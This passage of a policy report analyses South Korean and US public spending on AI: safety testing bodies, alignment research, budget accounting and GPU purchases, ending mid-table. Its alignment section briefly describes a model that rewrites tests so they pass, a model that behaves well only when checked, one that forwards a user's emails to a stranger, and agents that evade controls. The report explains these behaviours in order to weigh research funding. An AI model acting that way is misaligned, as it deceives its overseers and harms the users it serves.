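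The main American tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and revised its responsibilities. Its responsibilities include testing models for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The White House plan adds radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The testing continues under a name without the word "safety", so a search for American safety work that relied on that word would miss it.

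"Evaluation" is also an unreliable search term. The White House wants a national ecosystem for AI evaluations, which the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee describes as testing the performance and reliability of AI systems. Such tests can help show whether a product that reads X-rays is trustworthy, but an agency could spend a lot on them without checking whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

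South Korea's strategy committee put the National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency, in charge of preparing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that involve AI. The agency is also due to set up red teams for public-sector AI by mid-2027, with help from private security companies. The science ministry and the national AI safety institute have until the end of 2026 to produce a plan for safety technology and continuous testing of advanced AI.

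### Alignment research

Alignment research deals with the possibility that AI systems will not always try to do what people want. The other work described so far would be useful even if they did. Developers shape a model's aims by rewarding some kinds of behaviour during training, because they cannot write the aims in directly, and the model may learn something slightly different from what they meant. For example, a model rewarded whenever a program passes its tests can learn to rewrite the tests instead of repairing the program. A programmer will probably notice that, but the same kind of failure would be much harder to spot in a system that works alone for weeks and has learned to behave well when someone is checking.

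Alignment research grants pay for training methods, experiments and tools for examining models, and researchers often publish the results in papers. The most obvious users of this work are the companies that train frontier models, which can read the papers for free.

The American plan has a section headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, control means ensuring that AI systems remain under human control, and robustness means withstanding attacks from adversaries such as China. Robustness in this sense is cybersecurity. Control is closer to alignment, but alignment aims to build a system that would not try to evade its operators, whereas control aims to make any such attempt fail. Interpretability can help with either, and it can also help explain an AI system's decision about a loan.

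The White House recommends that CAISI, the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA prioritize all three. The recommendation does not itself appropriate money, and an agency could claim to follow it while mostly studying robustness.

The US government might increase demand for interpretability if developers that understood their own models had a better chance of winning its contracts. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, has urged federal agencies to favour interpretable AI when they buy systems, especially for high-stakes uses. It also wants the government to make agreements with AI companies and interpretability researchers to look for faults in critical systems.

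In the chip plan, South Korea's ministries wanted alignment technology by 2027. The global initiatives chapter of the 2026 action plan treats safety technology largely as a competition between countries. The strategy committee argues that winning it would also earn the world's trust, which would benefit Korean companies. Its examples of threats are fake news, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The science ministry and the safety institute have to plan for technology that could include alignment research but could just as well consist of better tests and filters.

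### Why industrial ministries favour products

Misuse defence, cybersecurity and trustworthiness suit an industrial ministry because it can treat them much like any other industry. Products and services in these fields have thousands of potential customers in Korea, and Korean companies can supply them. The strategy committee wants tax relief for small companies that buy Korean AI security products, a larger investment fund for cybersecurity, and subsidised subscriptions to security services. Companies that specialise in securing robots or AI agents would get research money, help with prototypes and certification, and support for selling abroad. A centre where they can test their products is due by the end of 2026.

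The committee admits that South Korea has only a few start-ups in AI security and no company with the skills to secure agents and robots. The argument for supporting Korean neural processing units (NPUs) is similar.

A ministry can also easily report success by counting the fakes a detector catches, the flaws a model finds and the companies that buy a product. Alignment has no comparable measure, because a model that passes every test may have the right aims or may have learned what testers look for.

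There are good reasons for these priorities besides commercial ones. People are losing money to voice phishing now, and hackers have broken into Korean companies and government networks. Experts disagree about how likely an AI with the wrong aims is to cause a catastrophe, so a minister would find it hard to justify neglecting today's victims to prevent one.

A bank that wants to stop fraud may buy a good detector without any subsidy. Public money makes more difference where everyone can use the results without paying, which is true of much alignment research. AI companies have a strong incentive to do the research that prevents failures customers notice, because customers will not pay for a model that ignores their instructions. That incentive is much weaker for failures that are rare or hidden, and if those are the dangerous ones, alignment needs public money more than fraud detection does.

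### Four borderline projects

A quick way to tell whether a project has much to do with alignment is to ask whether it would still help if an advanced AI system pursued the wrong aims.

A deepfake detector would help a little against an AI that pursued its own goals. It looks for traces of fabrication, so it could catch a fake whether a criminal had ordered it or an AI had made it for its own ends. But it could not show that the AI had such goals, and an AI can do a great deal of harm without faking a video.

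A filter for harmful requests checks what a user types and blocks questions such as how to grow anthrax. The South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT's list of technologies against misuse includes ways to suppress malicious content, which could mean a filter like this. Such a filter works only if the danger comes from the user. When the danger comes from the model, there may be no harmful request to block. For example, a user might ask for a summary of some emails, and the model might also forward them to a stranger. Similar technology can help in these cases if engineers use it to check the model's outputs and actions. A ministry that pays for a "safety filter" should find out whether it checks users' requests or what the model does.

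A tool that reads a model's internal activity is the most promising of the four. A large model carries out billions of calculations to produce an answer, and researchers try to work out what the patterns in them represent. If they found signs that a model had detected that it was being tested, they would know not to trust its good behaviour in the test. They could not rely on the model's written explanation, because it may not match the calculations. An "explainable AI" project might do much less, such as showing a customer which facts counted against a loan. Present tools give an incomplete picture, and even a good one would not correct a model's aims, but it could help people detect that something was wrong.

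South Korea's security model is the hardest to classify. If it helped to repair flaws in power stations and government networks, criminals and AIs with the wrong aims would both have fewer ways to break in. Security can also protect advanced models from thieves, who could copy a model and remove its safeguards. The White House plan includes technical standards for high-security data centres, to protect sensitive government AI work from foreign states. Security spending is therefore relevant to advanced AI. But South Korea's model is itself an AI system that can find flaws an attacker could exploit, and public bodies will be its first users. This ability would make the model more dangerous if its own aims were wrong.

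Some less conspicuous security measures do better on this test. For AI agents, the strategy committee recommends logs of their actions, automatic blocking of unauthorised actions, permissions, and records that people can audit. It is mainly worried about malfunctions, leaks of personal data and attackers who tamper with an agent's instructions. But a block on unauthorised payments works the same way whether the cause is a hacker, a bug or the agent's own aims. A very capable agent might find a way around these controls, so they are no substitute for alignment. They are still close to what American officials call control, and a Korean security company could sell them.

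## From announcement to money spent

After a ministry defines AGI or AI safety, it still has to find the money. Seven steps lead from a president's speech to a trained model or a working deepfake detector, and a project can be scaled back or cancelled at any of them.

A speech is not binding, so lawmakers can ignore it, and the speaker may leave office, as Yoon did the following year. The ministries then write a strategy with fields, dates and targets, but they may leave out the costs, as they did for AGI and AI safety in April 2024. Next, each ministry submits a budget request, and the budget ministry decides how much of it to support. In South Korea the cabinet approves the combined proposal around 1 September. The National Assembly then has until 2 December to approve the appropriation, and it can move money elsewhere. In December 2025 the two main parties moved 4.3 trillion won from AI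 programmes, policy funds and other items to other uses, according to The Korea Herald's *Assembly passes budget for 2026 before legal deadline* (2025).

After the vote, a ministry has permission to spend, but it still needs a contract with a company or a grant agreement with a university. It may find no good applicant, or GPUs may have become more expensive since officials wrote the request. Ministries often pay in instalments, so a late project can leave money unspent at the end of the year.

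The last step is to produce a result that somebody uses. South Korea's programme to equip "smart factories" fell short at this step because factories used the installed equipment less than expected. The National Assembly Futures Institute, a parliamentary research body, warns that AI spending could have the same outcome, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 예산 10조원 돌파했지만…"반도체·인프라 편중 여전* (2026). Officials still measure AI programmes by the number of GPUs bought and the floor area of data centres built.

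South Korea's AI money for 2027 has reached the fourth step. The National Assembly passed the budget late on 2 December 2026. On 8 December, the cabinet is due to approve the plan for releasing the money, so that ministries can start spending on 1 January, according to Segye Ilbo's *국회심의서 '4.1조원' 역대 최대 순증…국가채무비율 0.3%p 개선* (2026).

### How a headline grows

Governments can make a true funding figure look bigger in at least four ways. They can include private investment, which companies will pay for and may have planned anyway. They can add up several years of funding and announce the total. They can present existing programmes under a new name. They can also count the same money twice, for instance in both a chip plan and an AI plan.

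Suppose a government announces 10 trillion won for AI. Companies will put up 6 trillion of it, which leaves the state paying 4 trillion over five years, or 800 billion a year. Existing programmes account for 500 billion of that annual sum, and the government had already announced another 100 billion in the spring as part of a chip plan. The new public money is therefore 200 billion won a year, a fiftieth of the announced total.

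Governments have good reasons for some of this. A company deciding whether to hire fifty chip designers wants to know what the state will spend over five years, and a private factory built because the state supplied land and electricity is a real policy achievement. But such a total is misleading when compared with another country's annual research budget.

Relabelling is the hardest of the four to spot from outside. South Korea's climate response fund will spend 7.4 trillion won in 2027, up 187% from 2.6 trillion. The increase includes existing projects, because the government is closing a separate energy account and moving its projects into the fund, as Segye Ilbo's *기후부 2027년도 예산 25.2조…3대 메가 전력·용수에 집중 투자* (2026) explains. The climate ministry's whole budget rises by only 15.8%.

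The science ministry's accounts changed in a similar way. Its 2027 proposal drew 8.3 trillion won from a new Future Response Fund, which the government is filling mainly with extra tax revenue from the chip boom. But its money from the general account fell by 2.5 trillion, so its total budget rose by 5.8 trillion, according to the journalist Lee (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기부, 29.6조 편성…'AI 대전환' 9.4조 투입*. Treating the 8.3 trillion as the increase would overstate it by more than 40%.

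### From 5,000 trillion won to 9.4 trillion

In 2026, newspapers reported sums for South Korea's AI effort that differed by a factor of about 500. Nearly all of them are correct, but they cover different things.

| Won | What the figure counts | Period | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 5,000 trillion | Mainly Samsung's and SK's investment plans, some of them older | Ten years or more | Mostly companies |
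| 1,558 trillion | The three "megaprojects", as the presidential office adds them up | Ten years or more | Mostly companies |
| 21.3 trillion | The megaprojects and other AI programmes | 2027 | The state |
| About 16.5 trillion | AI programmes of all ministries | 2027 | The state |
| 9.4 trillion | AI programmes of the science ministry | 2027 | The state |
| 9.4 trillion | Yoon's 2024 pledge for AI and AI chips | To 2027 | The state |

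The two largest figures date from 29 June 2026, when President Lee Jae-myung, Yoon's successor, presented three megaprojects in semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centres. *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026) reports that the presidential office put the cost at 1,558 trillion won. This includes 800 trillion for four memory-chip factories in the south-west and 550 trillion for data centres, with SK, GS and Naver named as investors in the data centres. *South Korea unveils massive tech projects* (Yang, 2026) gives a total of nearly 5,000 trillion won.

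The accounting firm Samil PwC compares two investment lists in *Q&A로 보는 '3대 메가프로젝트'* (2026). The government's list comes to 1,461 trillion won and covers the factories, the data centres, 81 trillion for packaging high-bandwidth memory and 30 trillion for research on next-generation chips. The companies' list comes to about 4,755 trillion, including some earlier investment, and is probably the source of the "nearly 5 quadrillion" figure. The firm warns that the lists may overlap. One overlap is in the south-west, where SK counts 400 trillion won for memory production and two of the four factories on the government's list belong to SK Hynix, so adding the lists together would count those factories twice.

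The state's own funding is small. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, promised the chip industry 30 trillion won over 15 years, according to Yang. That is 2 trillion won a year, and the full sum is less than 2% of the presidential office's total. The government may contribute more by providing permits, land, water and power lines, without which the companies could not build.

The 21.3 trillion won, about $16 billion, is public money for a single year. The cabinet proposed it on 1 September 2026, and Jun (2026), in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*, describes it as money for the three megaprojects, up 97.2% from 2026. But in the breakdown in Seoul Shinmun's *3대 메가프로젝트·AI에 21.3조…李정부 '성장 승부수' 띄운다[2027년 예산안]* (2026), chips get 3.4 trillion, physical AI 3.1 trillion and data centres 0.5 trillion, together only a third of the total. Power and water get another 2.1 trillion. The largest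 item, 5.2 trillion, is for a Korean AI model. Another 2.4 trillion would bring AI into daily life, for example through software agents that renew a passport or book a train ticket, and 2.1 trillion would pay for AI education for 3.9 million people. These items add up to 18.8 trillion, which leaves 2.5 trillion unaccounted for.

In his budget speech in November, President Lee accurately described the 21.3 trillion won as money for "AI and the three megaprojects". But Stan (2026), in *South Korea will nearly double AI spending to $16B*, reports the speech as adding "a separate 4.7 trillion won" for frontier AI and a further 13.8 trillion for ten strategic technologies. The three figures add up to 39.8 trillion, but that total probably counts some money twice. The 4.7 trillion matches the GPUs and training data for the Korean model, which Seoul Shinmun lists within the 21.3 trillion. The journalist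 Lee reports that 5.8 trillion of the 13.8 trillion is research for the megaprojects, so much of that is probably included in the 21.3 trillion too.

The AI budget across all ministries is about 16.5 trillion won, a total that can be calculated from either of two reports. The science ministry's 9.4 trillion is 57% of the government's AI budget, according to Seo (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding*, reports that AI funding would rise by 67%, which would bring the 9.9 trillion of 2026 to the same total. The 4.8 trillion gap between this total and the 21.3 trillion is probably mostly spending that a megaproject needs but that hardly counts as AI, such as 1.5 trillion for the south-western chip cluster and 2.1 trillion for power and water.

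The science ministry would spend 5.6 trillion of its 9.4 trillion won for 2027 on obtaining top-level models and technology, 1.9 trillion on AI services, 1.2 trillion on what it calls an inclusive AI society, and 0.8 trillion on the megaprojects. Yoon's 2024 pledge was also for 9.4 trillion won, but the match is a coincidence. His pledge covered several years and was not limited to one ministry, whereas the 2027 figure is one ministry's budget for one year under a different president, so it is not evidence that the pledge was kept.

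### What the National Assembly passed

The final budget came to 825 trillion won, 4.1 trillion more than the government had proposed, after lawmakers added 10.3 trillion and cut 6.2 trillion. Most of the additions they publicized were for jobs, cheap credit, housing, schools and local government, but 15 billion won went to AI-controlled drone swarms and 18.1 billion to AI subscriptions for film and video producers.

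AI spending came through almost unchanged, as far as the ministries' accounts show. The science ministry's budget rose by 81.5 billion won, or 0.3%, and still includes 9.4 trillion for AI, according to Segye Ilbo's *과기정통부 2027년 예산 29.7조…정부 R&D 39.4조* (2026). The industry ministry has 3.7 trillion for the megaprojects and AI in manufacturing, including the 1.5 trillion for the chip cluster, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI·성장동력 집중… '3대 메가'에 119%↑ 3.7조 [내년도 예산안 처리]* (2026). The climate ministry has about 1.5 trillion for grid storage, substations, water supply and equity in two state utilities, with the equity accounting for 750 billion. The three ministries' amounts total 14.6 trillion, or roughly two-thirds of the 21.3 trillion.

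The remaining third is harder to check because officials compiled both the 21.3 trillion and the 16.5 trillion from many ministries' programmes, and neither total is a single line in the budget. Pressian's *법정시한 20분전…국회, '4조 순증' 역대최대 예산안 처리* (2026) reports that the small Rebuilding Korea Party, which the two big parties left out of their talks, complained that the final agreement did not state which projects had grown or by how much. The party had a motive to complain, but its claim would be easy to refute if such a list existed.

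The government may also adjust the Future Response Fund's spending by up to 20% without parliamentary approval, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027* (2026). The government had asked for 30%. If the science ministry's share of the fund is still about 8.3 trillion won and the limit applies to it evenly, ministers could change about 1.7 trillion won of that spending without another vote, which is more than the 1 trillion won pledged for AGI research in February 2025.

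### Three years of AI budgets

South Korea's AI budget was about 3.3 trillion won in 2025 and 9.9 trillion in 2026, and should be about 16.5 trillion in 2027. Some of this fivefold increase comes from how officials count AI spending.

The 3.3 trillion won was the original budget for 2025. A supplementary budget later that year raised AI spending to nearly 5.7 trillion, judging by the increase reported in Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026* (2025). The 2026 budget was about 75% higher than that, although the government and most newspapers described a tripling. The government had requested 10.1 trillion for 2026 and the appropriation was slightly lower, but ZDNet Korea was still reporting the higher figure in April 2026, almost five months after the vote.

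The range of projects counted as AI spending also changed. The government counted AI spending officially for the first time in the 2026 budget and found 738 projects, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to *AI에 나랏돈 10조…'집행 성적표'가 관건* (Kim, 2026). Ministries surely started many new projects, but when a president makes AI the national priority, officials also have a strong incentive to put "AI" in the names of projects only partly related to it, and there was no earlier official count for this one to match. ZDNet Korea's *대한민국 AI 3강 간다"…정부, 10조 프로젝트 공개* (2026) reports that the 2026 total also includes 300 billion won for a fund that invests in start-ups and 200 billion won for the National Growth Fund. The start-ups may not receive the money for years.

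Yoon's pledge looks modest beside these figures. His 9.4 trillion won, spread evenly over 2025, 2026 and 2027, would be 3.1 trillion a year, close to the original 2025 budget. The AI budgets for those three years total almost 30 trillion, so South Korea has probably far exceeded the pledged amount, though the later count covers more kinds of spending. These totals don't show how much any single field in the plan received, and a government can triple its AI budget without funding alignment research at all.

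### The American gap between targets and votes

In the United States, the usual problem has been that Congress did not fund ambitious targets. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that Congress had created, recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That would have meant spending $16 billion in 2025, but actual spending that year was roughly $3.3 billion.

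American law also distinguishes authorising spending from appropriating it, though news reports often blur the two. An authorisation sets up a programme and names a sum that Congress may vote later, but only an appropriation provides the money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion to encourage companies to build factories. It mostly just authorised spending on scientific research. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research in computing, was authorised to receive $81 billion over five years. That total included $16.7 billion for 2025, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion for that year.

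The chip factories had their funding from the start, while the scientists had to request theirs every year, with no guarantee of getting it. South Korean ministers face less of this risk. The president's party leads the Assembly, and lawmakers need the government's consent to increase a budget item. The South Korean government's September budget proposal is therefore a much better guide to the final budget than a US authorisation is.

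American companies have still built the world's best models, mostly with private money, so the missed target is a poor measure of American AI as a whole. It matters more for research that companies have little reason to fund.

### Money before plans

The National Assembly Budget Office, which checks the government's figures for lawmakers, thinks South Korea has moved too quickly. In November 2025 it objected to a plan for ten ministries to run a programme for bringing AI products to market, with each ministry separately managing part of essentially the same work. Critics noted that ministers wanted to found a national AGI institute without having settled its structure or cost. The institute received its funding anyway. According to Kim, its role and its relation to existing laboratories were still under discussion when the office reviewed the budget in January 2026.

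The office also complained that some AI projects were not put through a preliminary feasibility study because the budget classifies them under telecommunications, though they had more to do with small businesses, farming or fisheries. Large public projects in South Korea normally go through this study, in which outside experts assess whether the project is worth its cost. An official at the office told Asia Business Daily that large projects could go ahead without any such review.

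The government responds that delay is harmful too. It calls the next three years a critical window for leadership in physical AI, and President Lee wants to use tax revenue from the chip boom to keep growth from falling as the workforce shrinks. For research projects of at least 100 billion won, the government has cut the review from about two years to three months. There is a good case for the shorter review, because a GPU chosen at the start of a two-year study would be outdated by the time the purchase was approved.

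But the argument from speed works best where the purpose is already clear. GPUs have a clear use, and if one laboratory does not need them, another will. The argument is weaker for an institute with no defined task, because defining the task takes a few weeks, not two years. The pace of the field also does not explain why ten ministries have to run the same programme separately.

### Reading a new announcement

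A reader with a fresh headline and ten minutes can find out most of what matters by asking:

1. How much of the sum is the state's own money, and how much of that is loans or equity?
2. How many years does it cover? Divide before comparing it with anything.
3. Has a legislature voted the money, or has a minister only asked for it?
4. What did the same programmes receive last year, under whatever name they had then? If there was a supplementary budget, use that as the starting point.
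5. Does the sum also appear in another plan, perhaps one for chips, energy or regional development?
6. Has anyone signed a contract, and what must the recipient deliver besides proof of having spent the money?

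## Chips and computing power

In September 2026, South Korea's cabinet proposed spending 3.85 trillion won on about 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs, the largest item in the country's AI budget for 2027. By Seo's figures, this purchase of foreign chips would take up 41% of the science ministry's AI budget. The amount is also more than four times what the ministry requested in early 2025 for seven years of AGI research.

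Computing power, or compute, has sometimes come second in funding. In South Korea's 2026 budget, the National Assembly Budget Office counted 2.9 trillion won for developing technology and 2.5 trillion for infrastructure and research facilities, according to Kim. But spending on GPUs has grown very fast. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't earmarks over $1.44 billion to acquire 50,000 GPUs* (2025) reports that it was about 100 billion won two years before the government proposed 2.1 trillion for 2026.

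### Why governments buy compute

*AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안*, the Korean ministries' plan of February 2025, compares two training runs for large AI models. An American company, evidently Meta, trained a model with 405 billion parameters on about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs in 54 days. A Korean company, evidently LG, trained one with 32 billion parameters on 512 H100s in 120 days, a pace at which a team can try only three ideas a year. Measured in GPU-days, the American company used about 14 times as much computing, yet it finished in less than half the time.

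When DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong model and said it had needed only about 2,000 deliberately slowed-down GPUs, some people concluded that chips mattered less than previously thought. The Korean ministries drew the opposite conclusion, because the whole of South Korea had only 1,961 H100s in 2023.

A ministry can also buy GPUs quickly. In 2026, cloud companies had from 12 March to 13 April to bid for a project worth 2.08 trillion won. South Korea's science ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group, and expected the first machines to be running by the end of the year, Digital Today reports. It could not have spent that much on AI researchers in the same time, because the country doesn't have enough of them. An official at the agency in charge of the purchase argued that the AI race might be decided by the first half of 2027, according to ZDNet Korea's *'베라루빈'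 확보 속도전…'AI G3' 노린 정부, 주도권 경쟁 본격화* (2026). People who run a purchasing programme have a reason to think so, but a minister who believes it will prefer anything that can arrive within months.

The GPUs are easy to count when they arrive, which makes them a convenient success to report. The purchase also helps existing South Korean industries. Nvidia's GPUs need high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung and SK Hynix have about 80% of the world market for it, according to ZDNet Korea, so part of the money is likely to return to South Korea. The cloud companies also benefit because they run the machines.

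### Three aims in one budget

"AI and chips" spending usually covers making chips at home, buying chips from abroad, and building data centres with the power and water they need. The 2027 proposal gives 3.4 trillion won to domestic chipmaking, 3.9 trillion to buying foreign chips, 0.5 trillion to data centres, and 2.1 trillion to their power and water.

Most of the chipmaking money has little to do with AI processors. The largest item is 1.5 trillion won for the south-western cluster of four memory factories. A new 2.6 trillion won semiconductor account, separate from the general budget, should give such programmes steadier funding from 2027. The industry ministry controls 2.1 trillion won of it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea sets $15.6 billion budget for chips and AI initiatives in 2027*.

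The money for power and water also goes largely to these factories. The climate ministry proposed 1.55 trillion won for their electricity supply and 386 billion won for their water. The four plants would need about 6.3 gigawatts, as much as four or five Korean nuclear reactors produce. South Korea's planned national AI computing centre would need 80 megawatts when finished, about an eightieth as much. An exporter of memory chips would want most of this infrastructure even if nobody in Korea trained AI models.

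### What the GPU price covers

At 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs, each GPU costs 390 million won, or about $290,000 at the rate of roughly 1,350 won to the dollar that newspapers used. This is high for a chip because the ministry is buying complete racks, so the price also covers 36 central processors per rack, the switches and network cards that let the GPUs work together, and liquid cooling. A budget document that a lawmaker's office obtained lists 140 racks at 27.5 billion won each, according to Money Today's *Next-generation chip 'Rubin' grows increasingly expensive* (2026). With 72 GPUs per rack, the order comes to 10,080 GPUs at 382 million won each.

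Even so, the budget looks high. The investment firm Bernstein estimated in June that a rack would cost $9.1 million, or about 12.3 billion won, less than half the 27.5 billion won South Korea budgeted. Money Today's *Next-generation chip 'Rubin' keeps getting more expensive* (2026) reports that the government said it had allowed for infrastructure costs and for price rises caused by the GPU shortage. Nvidia had warned customers of an increase of around 15%. That would raise Bernstein's estimate to about 14 billion won and still leave 13 billion per rack, or almost 1.9 trillion won for the whole order, to cover everything else. An Nvidia representative said that networking, cooling and storage can push up the total, and that South Korea was unlikely to have set an especially high price. This is weak reassurance because Nvidia is the seller. The ministry could still sign a contract for less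 than the budgeted amount.

The price per GPU has risen steeply since the ministries first estimated it.

| Purchase | GPUs | Total (won) | Per GPU (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of February 2025, for H100s | 10,000 | 0.8 trillion | 80 million |
| 2025 | 13,000 | 1.46 trillion | 112 million |
| 2026 | 9,704 | 2.08 trillion | 214 million |
| 2027, proposed | 10,080 | 3.85 trillion | 382 million |

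The OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) is the source of the figures for the 2025 purchase. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because later chips do more work and the totals may not cover the same equipment. The ministry estimates that its 9,704 GPUs for 2026, a mixture of Vera Rubins and slightly older B300s, can do the work of about 19,000 B200s, the generation before. Adjusted for this difference in performance, the 2026 price is about 109 million won per B200 equivalent, close to the price per GPU in 2025. The ministry is therefore paying more per chip mostly because each chip does more, but computing doesn't seem to have become much cheaper.

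It is unclear exactly how much of the 3.85 trillion won was approved by the National Assembly. The ministry's account of the final budget gives a single figure, 4.6 trillion won, for GPUs, data and training people. SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대* notes that the published explanation was only about two pages long. Since the September proposal had 4.65 trillion won for GPUs and data alone, lawmakers probably cut little or nothing.

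### Targets for 2028 and 2030

South Korea's government has changed its GPU target several times. It first wanted 30,000 by 2030. In February 2025, Yoo Sang-im, then the science minister, called for reaching that number by early 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Must Secure 15,000 GPUs Within the Year"*. By August the target was 50,000, of which companies would buy 15,000, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Government allocates 10.1 trillion won for AI in budget* (2025). In its February 2026 action plan, the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) set a deadline of late 2028 for a government-led effort to secure at least 50,000 GPUs. The Budget Office puts the planned number at 52,000.

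The figure of 52,000 is probably the sum of four projects: 13,000 GPUs bought in 2025, 15,000 planned for 2026, 9,000 in a new national supercomputer, and 15,000 in the national computing centre. But in 2026 the ministry bought 9,704 more powerful GPUs instead of the planned 15,000 B200s, which gave it a third fewer chips but about 30% more computing power than planned. A target that counts GPUs encourages a ministry to buy many old ones, so a target for total computing power would be better. The 10,080 GPUs for 2027 are in addition to the 52,000, according to the second Money Today article.

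The target for 2030 is 260,000, according to Asia Business Daily. The state's purchases cover about a fifth of that, so companies would have to buy most of the rest.

Work on South Korea's national AI computing centre started on 3 August 2026 in Haenam, in the far south-west, and the centre should open in 2028, as Kim Hyun reports in *해남서 국가AI컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽...정부·민간 2조 4000억 투입* (2026). It will cost 2.4 trillion won. The owner is a joint company set up by the science ministry, the National Growth Fund and the only bidder, a consortium led by Samsung SDS. The centre is planned to start with 15,000 GPUs and 40 megawatts of power and to reach 50,000 GPUs and 80 megawatts by 2030.

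The centre's first phase allows 2.7 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and everything else in the building. The second adds 35,000 GPUs but only 40 megawatts, or 1.1 kilowatts per GPU, even though Nvidia's newer GPUs have generally needed more electricity than older ones. The centre will therefore need more power or fewer chips, unless most of the additional chips are low-power Korean NPUs.

### Nvidia now, Korean chips later

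The ministries set a goal of 50% Korean chips in the centre by 2030 but did not define the 50%. If it means half of 50,000 chips, Korean companies would have to deliver 25,000. If it means half of the computing power, they would have to deliver many more, because a typical NPU does less work than a large GPU. Reports of the start of construction describe a less ambitious arrangement. The centre will have a zone where companies can test Korean chips, and it will help the ones that perform well into commercial service (Seo, 2026, *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축*).

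Asia Business Daily's *"Replacing GPUs Is Not Easy"* reports that South Korea's government cut the budget of K-Cloud, its programme to fill data centres with Korean chips, by 57%, partly because the NPUs were slower and less useful than officials had hoped. The remaining budget is 403 billion won for 2025 to 2030, about a tenth of the GPU order for 2027 alone.

Public spending on Nvidia's chips also makes Korean NPUs harder to sell, because a laboratory that gets free time on Nvidia's Vera Rubin has no reason to struggle with an unfamiliar chip. But if the ministry forced model developers to train on Korean NPUs, the developers would fall further behind, and South Korea could end up with bad models and with bad chips that sell only because developers have to use them.

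In response, the government has a two-track strategy. It buys GPUs, mostly for training, and helps NPU companies enter the inference market. This makes technical sense because inference is easier to divide among smaller chips, and low electricity use matters more when millions of people use a model every day. The National Growth Fund provides most of the capital. It plans to put 50 trillion won into AI and semiconductors over five years, including about 10 trillion in 2026, Asia Business Daily reports.

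South Korea's strategic industry fund approved a direct investment of 640 billion won in the NPU designer Rebellions in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea. That total may include money from other investors, since W.Media's *South Korea pouring trillions into its AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the fund provided only 100 billion of the 560 billion won in a similar deal with the model developer Upstage. Either way, the investment is far larger than the 90 billion won that the ministry proposed for 2027 to build showcase systems with Korean chips (Money Today, *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government*, 2026).

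The strategy's weakness is that investment doesn't create customers. The government's best chance to become a customer itself is "AI for All", a free chatbot and set of software agents for the whole population. The service will run trained models for a huge number of people, which is the work NPUs are supposed to do, but officials planned it around Nvidia's chips. Its 2027 budget of 250 billion won includes rent for around 2,000 B200s, which a ministry official said could serve 10 million people a day. If Korean NPUs took over even a quarter of this work, their designers would have a better reference for foreign buyers than any test zone could give them. A service that must launch by the end of the year is a bad place to try out new hardware, so the case for switching is stronger from 2027. The strategy committee wants a plan for public purchases of Korean AI chips by the end of 2026.

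### How other governments spend the money

The European Union concentrates on very large data centres. Its planned AI gigafactories are joint projects of governments and companies, and in 2025 the European Commission wanted each to have about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. That averages about €4.3 billion each, more than twice the cost of the Korean centre. Like South Korea, Europe depends on Nvidia, because no European company sells a chip that could replace Nvidia's in these data centres. Europe's position is worse because it has no memory industry like South Korea's to recover part of the money.

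Japan has made the opposite choice with Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to manufacture some of the world's most advanced chips in Hokkaido. By spring 2025 the Japanese government had promised it about 1.7 trillion yen, with more to follow, and mass production was due in 2027. Rapidus would make chips that other companies design, so Japan is paying for a stage of the supply chain that South Korea already has in Samsung. The factory could one day supply AI companies, but it provides no computing time to Japanese researchers in the meantime. Rapidus also has to win customers from Taiwan's TSMC, the leading contract manufacturer, which has decades of experience. If the factory fails, the government may be left with almost nothing it can use, which makes it a riskier investment than GPUs that still work when they are outdated.

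Canada's compute strategy, published in December 2024, allocates up to C$700 million to encourage commercial data centres, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. The subsidy for smaller companies is probably the most useful idea for South Korea, because it lets a company rent whatever chip suits the job, and the government doesn't have to guess which one. The Korean centre also plans vouchers and discounts, according to Cho in *삼성SDS, 2.5조원 규모 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 착공*, but they will apply to its own machines.

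The United Kingdom runs public supercomputers mainly for research. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. The government had promised its AI safety institute priority access in 2023, before the machine existed.

### Is compute spending AGI spending?

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has argued that a country needs frontier models to reach AGI, and GPUs to build frontier models. On this view, all the money for GPUs is money for AGI. The argument is strongest for the 2027 order, which is for a state-backed project to build a frontier model. Officials chose the number of GPUs by estimating what it would take to build a model on the scale of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The government plans to contribute the GPUs as an equity investment, which companies have to match with their own money, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5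 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026).

Most other public GPUs in South Korea have different jobs.

| GPUs | Who uses them |
|---|---|
| 10,080 in the 2027 proposal | The state-backed frontier project |
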